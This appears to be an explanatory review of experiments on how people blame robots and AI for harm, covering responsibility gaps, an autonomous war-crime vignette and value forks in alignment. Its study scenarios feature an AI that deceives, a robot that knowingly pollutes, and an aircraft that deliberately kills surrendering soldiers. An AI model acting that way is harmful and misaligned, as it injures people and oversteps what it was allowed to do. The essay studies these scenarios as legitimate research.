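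Knowledge mattered most, and people blamed Jarvis more for knowing about the pollution whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame that other factors left unexplained, and the kind of agent explained about 4%. People thought the conduct was equally wrong for all three agents, but in most versions they blamed the robot somewhat less than the others. Stuart and Kneer had expected blame for the company to fall between blame for the human and blame for the robot, but people blamed the company about as much as the human.

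Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant it literally when they agreed that the robot knew. Participants rated four statements on the same screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" in scare quotes, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people meant it only figuratively, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people literally attribute knowledge to it.

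This test is weaker than it looks. Participants rated each statement separately, so they could accept "had information" without rejecting "knew". They also gave the plain and scare-quoted versions similar ratings for the human employee. Those ratings would probably have differed if participants had taken the quotation marks to mean "not really", so many may have ignored the marks. The story also said that Jarvis knew, much as the hotel story said what the robot Ken was thinking, so participants may only have been repeating what they had read.

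People don't attribute every mental state to machines, though. In a study of AI art by Mikalonytė and Kneer, which Stuart and Kneer summarise, participants accepted that a machine's work could be art but were unwilling to call the machine an artist or attribute artistic intentions to it. Knowing that a fertilizer pollutes may require a less sophisticated mind than making art on purpose. But many people did attribute an intention to deceive to Ken, so the reluctance can't be about intentions in general. The Jarvis experiment doesn't help much here, because participants mostly denied that even the human wanted to pollute the water.

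### Robots that people blame more than humans

The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues had already found that roughly 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents. Some of their experiments used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People blamed a human more than a robot for diverting the trolley, but blamed the robot more for letting it run on.

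In a later experiment, people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for failing to save the larger number, but they put more blame on machines that looked less human.

Malle and colleagues suggest that people may not accept the same justifications from a robot as from a human. In their preprint, Stuart and Kneer could not confirm the extra blame for robots. But the two results needn't conflict. In a trolley problem, someone dies whichever choice the agent makes, so the agent has a justification that people can accept or reject. Jarvis used a dangerous fertilizer to grow more potatoes, which is a poor justification for a human or a robot.

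*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that people also blame robots that give moral advice more than they blame human advisers. The difference was clear when the advice was to do nothing (effect size 0.56) but uncertain when it was to act (0.26). This pattern resembles the trolley results, although a direct test of whether the type of advice mattered was inconclusive.

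### Less blame when harm occurs

Surprisingly, participants in the Jarvis experiment blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because a bad outcome usually makes people blame a human more.

The evidence for it is weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = .047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = .078). With about 45 people in each version and many comparisons, either difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the ending affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the human and the company, and that people blamed the robot less than the other two when harm occurred.

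In the published paper, Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real harm, people play down the robot's guilt so that they can keep looking for a human to hold responsible. This would be an attempt to close a responsibility gap, in which nobody can justly be held responsible. If nobody is harmed, on this account, people have no need to look for a human and can blame the robot freely.

The preprint offered two more explanations. People may use blame to teach, and they may be willing to teach a robot that avoided causing harm by luck, but after a disaster they would rather teach the human behind it. Or people may want to make an example of someone, which would not work with a robot because unplugging it in public would not deter other robots. All three explanations assume that people turn to a human when harm occurs, but Stuart and Kneer asked only about Jarvis, so their experiment can't test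 any of them.

If the effect is real, it could make it harder for companies to shift blame onto their machines. Stuart and Kneer also warn that a robot that learns from people's reactions might learn to take riskier actions, because it would receive less blame after causing harm than after avoiding it by luck.

Two other results count against the effect. Hong found that people blame AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that this difference grows with the harm. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), used a similar fertilizer story with 347 people and found that the ending made no significant difference to blame for the robot. The robot in that story knew only of a 20% risk of pollution, so it was not an exact repeat, but a strong inverse effect should probably still have shown up.

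### Whether the owner gets less blame

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* mainly examined how capable a robot must be before people blame it for recklessness, and whether its owner then gets less blame. Kneer and Stuart described three versions of Jarvis. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "yield" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more capable version had all of these concepts, could hold a conversation and could work out what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions and learned about distress, for example, from having a low battery.

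People thought the simplest robot was much less reckless than the others and blamed it less, but the quasi-emotions made no significant difference. Kneer and Stuart think the threshold for blame is the ability to understand other minds. Their experiment can't isolate that ability, because the middle version gained several at once. A robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is putting health at risk, and that alone might explain the result. The story is also a little confusing, since even the robot without a concept of pollution is supposedly aware of a 20% chance of it.

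People judged Shill & Co. less reckless, and its decision to use a robot less wrong, when it relied on the more capable robots than when it relied on the simplest version. Kneer and Stuart also report that blame shifts from the owner to the robot, but the drop in blame for the company just missed statistical significance (*p* = .055). Kneer's worry that blaming deceptive robots might let their users escape blame rests partly on this result, so the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

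Even a clear drop in blame for the company could be explained by its choice of a better tool, rather than by participants moving some of the company's guilt to the robot. Putting a machine in charge of a dangerous fertilizer is more careless if the machine can't understand the danger. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how guilty the robot seems without changing how suitable it is for the job.

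Kneer and Stuart advise caution about attributing rich mental states to AI, because companies could exploit the way people judge robots. *Who is responsible?* (2025) treats blaming robots as a possible form of scapegoating, which is wrong because it knowingly misplaces blame. A company would be scapegoating in this sense if it called its robot an independent decision-maker to escape blame, but participants who sincerely believe that Jarvis knew the risk are not. The paper also raises the question of whether robots free some people from blame more than others.

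## Who answers for what an AI does, and how it should choose

If people blame a robot for polluting the groundwater, it matters whether they should have blamed a human instead. Some philosophers argue that sometimes no human is to blame. They start from the principle of control, which also gives rise to the puzzle of moral luck. Under this principle, a driver whose wheel comes off is not to blame for the crash if she drives carefully and has the car checked regularly.

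### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle to machines that learn. Their behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict, so the people who design, own or use them may have too little control to deserve blame for the harm the machines do. It also seems to make little sense to blame the machines themselves, which leaves a responsibility gap.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft has reasons, perhaps the cost of guarding prisoners or revenge for destroyed robot comrades, but none that justify the killing. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He doesn't think the aircraft is responsible either, because responsibility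 requires the possibility of punishment and a machine can't suffer. Since the rules of just war presuppose that somebody is responsible for the killing, he concludes that such weapons should be prohibited.

John Danaher added a claim about psychology in 2016. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, set out the combined argument roughly like this:

1. A self-learning, autonomous system cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
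2. In some situations, it would also be unjust to hold any human responsible for it.
3. So such a system can do harm for which nobody can justly take the blame. This is the responsibility gap.
4. When an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them.
5. So people will sometimes look for someone to punish when there is no fitting target. This is the retribution gap.

A vignette experiment can directly test the claim about what people want, but not the claims about machines and humans, which are about who deserves blame. Sparrow makes one other empirical claim, that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible robot.

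Many philosophers reject the claim about humans. Sven Nyholm, for example, argues that people who supervise a machine can be responsible for the harm it does, much as they can be for harm done by people they supervise. Others accept that the gap exists but think the benefits of autonomous systems can outweigh it.

How much the retribution gap matters also depends on whether the wish to punish deserves respect. Danaher thinks it does, and worries that if the wish often goes unsatisfied, people may lose trust in the law or opponents of retribution may gain ground. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, largely accepts Danaher's account of how people behave but questions whether their wish to punish shows what is right. If it is a poor guide to justice, a society might lose nothing of value by outgrowing it.

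### A war crime by a human or a machine

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment, which the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse helped to fund. In the scenario, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Half the participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the other half read that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions.

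Of the 398 people recruited, 307 remained after exclusions: 103 in the United States, 117 in Germany and 87 in Japan. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how wrong the bombing was, then how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general each were. The table gives the size (*d*) of the difference between the human and robot versions. The figures for wrongness and for the average of the two responsibility ratings come from Kneer and Christen (2023), a draft with the same sample.

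| Judgment | United States | Germany | Japan | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.07 | no significant difference |
| Pilot's moral responsibility | 0.62 | 1.22 | 0.80 | human pilot |
| General's moral responsibility | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.70 | general who sent the robot |
| Average of pilot and general | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.22 | no significant difference |

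People held the robot less responsible than the human pilot, but they did not reject the idea that it could be responsible. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany. In Japan it did not differ significantly from the midpoint, which Kneer and Christen also count as evidence against Sparrow. But participants can be split and still average near the midpoint. If half agreed with Sparrow and answered 1 while the other half answered 7, the average would be 4.

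Kneer and Christen fear that blame placed on a machine excuses the people behind it. This could happen by accident, or because a manufacturer or an army encourages it. They say that their participants partly excused the human who worked with an autonomous system, but the most direct comparison suggests the opposite, since people in all three countries held the general more responsible for sending the robot than for sending Woods. In the United States and Germany, they clearly held the general responsible only when he sent the robot.

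The claim about excuses rests on a different comparison. The general who sent the robot still got lower ratings than Woods did for dropping the bomb himself. But Woods committed the war crime, while the general had ordered an attack on a factory, so we would expect a difference even if people excused neither of them. Replacing Woods with a machine does remove the human whom people held most responsible, and the general's higher ratings don't fully make up for this, but that doesn't mean people excused the general.

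Kneer and Christen cite better evidence for the worry. Feier and colleagues found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than when they delegate it to a person.

Kneer and Christen take the average of the two ratings as evidence for Danaher's view. They argue that people who believed in responsibility gaps would have held neither the robot nor the general responsible, but the average was well above the midpoint and about as high as when both the pilot and the general were human. When the pilot was a robot, the pilot's ratings fell and the general's rose, so the average stayed level. People may have wanted someone to blame and turned to the general. Or they may have thought it reckless to send a weapon that makes its own decisions, in which case they saw no gap.

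None of the questions was about punishment, although the retribution gap is a claim about the wish to punish. Ratings of responsibility are a poor substitute for such questions, because in Kneer's experiments on luck many people blamed two agents equally but still punished them differently. In a note to the draft, Kneer and Christen concede that the evidence on whether people are natural retributivists is mixed, and that ideas about punishment may not carry over to blame, but they set both points aside. Their results support the claim that people still hold someone responsible when an autonomous machine commits a war crime, which is weaker than Danaher's claim.

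Participants may also have read "responsible" loosely, as when someone says that bad brakes were responsible for a crash. Kneer and Christen tried to prevent this by asking about causal responsibility immediately before moral responsibility. The average answers to the two questions differed, so participants are unlikely to have treated them as the same question, but some of the moral ratings could still partly reflect judgments about causation.

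A deliberate massacre is also an extreme case. In a study reported on the blog of Bauer (2026), two students, Frederike Lüttich and Jule Rüterbories, asked 420 people in Germany about a more ordinary one, in which a car either hits a pedestrian or swerves into a wall. When a human was driving, 58% said the driver was morally responsible, and when the car drove itself, 44% said the car was. The difference was in the same direction as for the pilots, and a large minority again held the machine responsible. Kneer and Christen themselves call for studies with more scenarios and with participants from outside rich, industrialised democracies.

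### Deciding together with an AI

EMEX2 acts alone, but many AI systems advise a person who makes the decision. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), which Kneer co-wrote, compared the two arrangements for ethical decisions. Participants worked with a human or AI expert who either advised them or made the decision. The researchers measured how much participants trusted and relied on the expert, and how responsible they thought the expert was.

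Someone may rely on an AI because it calculates well without trusting its moral judgment, or follow its advice and then feel that the responsibility is theirs alone. Kneer and Christen list the study both among those that fit the philosophers' prediction that people judge machines more leniently than humans and among those in which people are fairly willing to blame machines. The ratings of EMEX2 show that both can be true.

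Because people can trust a bad adviser, Kneer, Michele Loi and Christen measure calibrated trust in their preprint *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*. In general, trust is calibrated when it matches the adviser's reliability. If a system is right 70% of the time and its users expect it to be right 90% of the time, they trust it too much, even if they report only modest trust on a 7-point scale.

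Calibration is difficult if people can't tell when a machine will fail. In another study Kneer co-wrote, listed on PhilPeople, people were worse at predicting an AI's performance on a task than a human's, and didn't realize it. This is relevant to the second premise of the gap argument, because a supervisor who can't foresee a failure has less control over it. It also suggests that supervisors may overestimate their control.

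One proposed remedy is to build human control into the system. With a human "in the loop", a weapon waits for a person's approval before it fires, and with a human "on the loop", it acts unless a person stops it. According to Bauer, Kneer announced a talk at Roma Tre University in March 2026 with new data on whether such arrangements avoid responsibility gaps. If people are bad at predicting what machines will do, having a human on the loop looks weaker because the person must recognise a mistake before it happens, though requiring approval achieves little if the person approves everything.

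Kneer and Christen think philosophers' guesses about how people assign blame are too fragile a basis for policy recommendations. They neither endorse nor reject Sparrow's ban, but they call deliberately shifting blame onto machines a serious threat. They also warn that people could get so used to machines that nobody answers for that they stop wanting to punish even those who are really at fault. Kneer's proposal for an algorithm to advise judges fits these concerns, because it leaves the decision and the responsibility with a human.

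### When people want a machine to choose differently

Engineers also have to decide beforehand what a machine should choose. In the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues reviewed attempts to build ethics into machines. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they classified these attempts by ethical theory and by the technical and non-technical aspects of putting it into practice. For example, programmers can write moral rules into a system directly or have it infer what people value from their choices and feedback.

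Either way, they need a standard for the machine to meet. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions, often base this standard on how humans ought to act. Kneer and Viehoff challenge this approach in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025). They studied value forks, where people apply different moral standards to an AI and a human in the same situation. According to Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), Kneer and Viehoff found a value fork in decisions about scarce resources, where people were more likely to think the decision-maker should choose the fair option over the most beneficial one if it was an AI than if it was a human.

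Fairness and benefit can conflict. Suppose two patients are dying and there is only enough medicine to save one. If the first patient gets it, a little will be left over to cure a stranger's sore throat. A rule that maximises benefit always saves the first patient. Someone who cares about fair chances might toss a coin, because a sore throat seems too trivial to decide who lives. Such views are called partially aggregative because they let some benefits add up but treat others as irrelevant beside a much weightier claim. In three earlier experiments with 383 participants, Kneer and Viehoff found that such intuitions were widespread.

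If people want a human to save the first patient and an AI to toss a coin, "align AI with human values" could mean that the AI should do what people think a human should do, or what they think an AI should do. The choice of training method might determine which standard the AI follows without anyone noticing. A system that learns by copying doctors would pick up the standard for humans, while one that learns from people's ratings of its own decisions might pick up the standard for machines.

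A fork could still reflect consistent values, because people may be applying one principle to two different situations. A doctor might face such a choice once in a career, while a hospital's software could make it thousands of times. Someone might reasonably care more about fair chances when the same patients would lose every time. Developers would then need to know which facts about the machine account for the difference.

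Chen and Xie cite a study by Chu and Liu of dilemmas in which an agent can save several people by using one victim as a means. More participants thought a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should. So people seem to want a machine to give less weight to total benefit than a human does when it hands out scarce resources, but more weight when it can sacrifice one person to save others.

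### When people can see the programmers

Chen and Xie object that studies of value forks usually present the machine as if nobody had designed it. In their preregistered experiment, 1,002 American adults read a version of the trolley problem in which diverting a runaway train would save four miners but kill another. The agent was either a repairman or an advanced repair robot. Two further versions added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and participants judged either the robot or the engineers. The table gives the share who approved of diverting the train, or of programming the robot to do so.

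| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. But with only about 250 people in each group, the data are consistent with a real gap of ten points on what they should do. The result doesn't contradict Kneer and Viehoff, who had observed that forks are unlikely in standard dilemmas like this one because most people favour saving the larger number.

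Mentioning the robot's engineers made people less likely to think it should divert the train. The share who thought it should was 10.4 percentage points lower than for a robot with no visible designers, and the share who thought the engineers should program it to do so was 13.4 points lower. Chen and Xie conclude that alignment has three possible targets: how a human should act, how an AI should act, and how a designer should program it. A system could meet the standard for an AI and still seem wrong to people once they learn that someone designed it to behave that way.

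The evidence for a separate standard for designers is weaker when they are compared with the repairman. The engineers were 7.8 points below him on what they should do, which just missed significance (*p* = .058), and 8.2 points below him on what was permissible, which was borderline (*p* = .050). Nearly two-thirds of participants still wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice, so the standard was stricter only in that a larger minority objected.

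Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, and people may dislike the rule more than the single act. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Participants' written comments give little support to the second explanation for the engineers. Only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without visible designers, which had the highest approval. The analysis was exploratory and a language model sorted the comments, so these small differences are weak evidence.

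The story also left open whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data. Chen and Xie suggest that people might judge an explicit rule more strictly because it seems more deliberate. If so, the strict judgments may not carry over to machines that learn, which Matthias thought their designers could not fully control.
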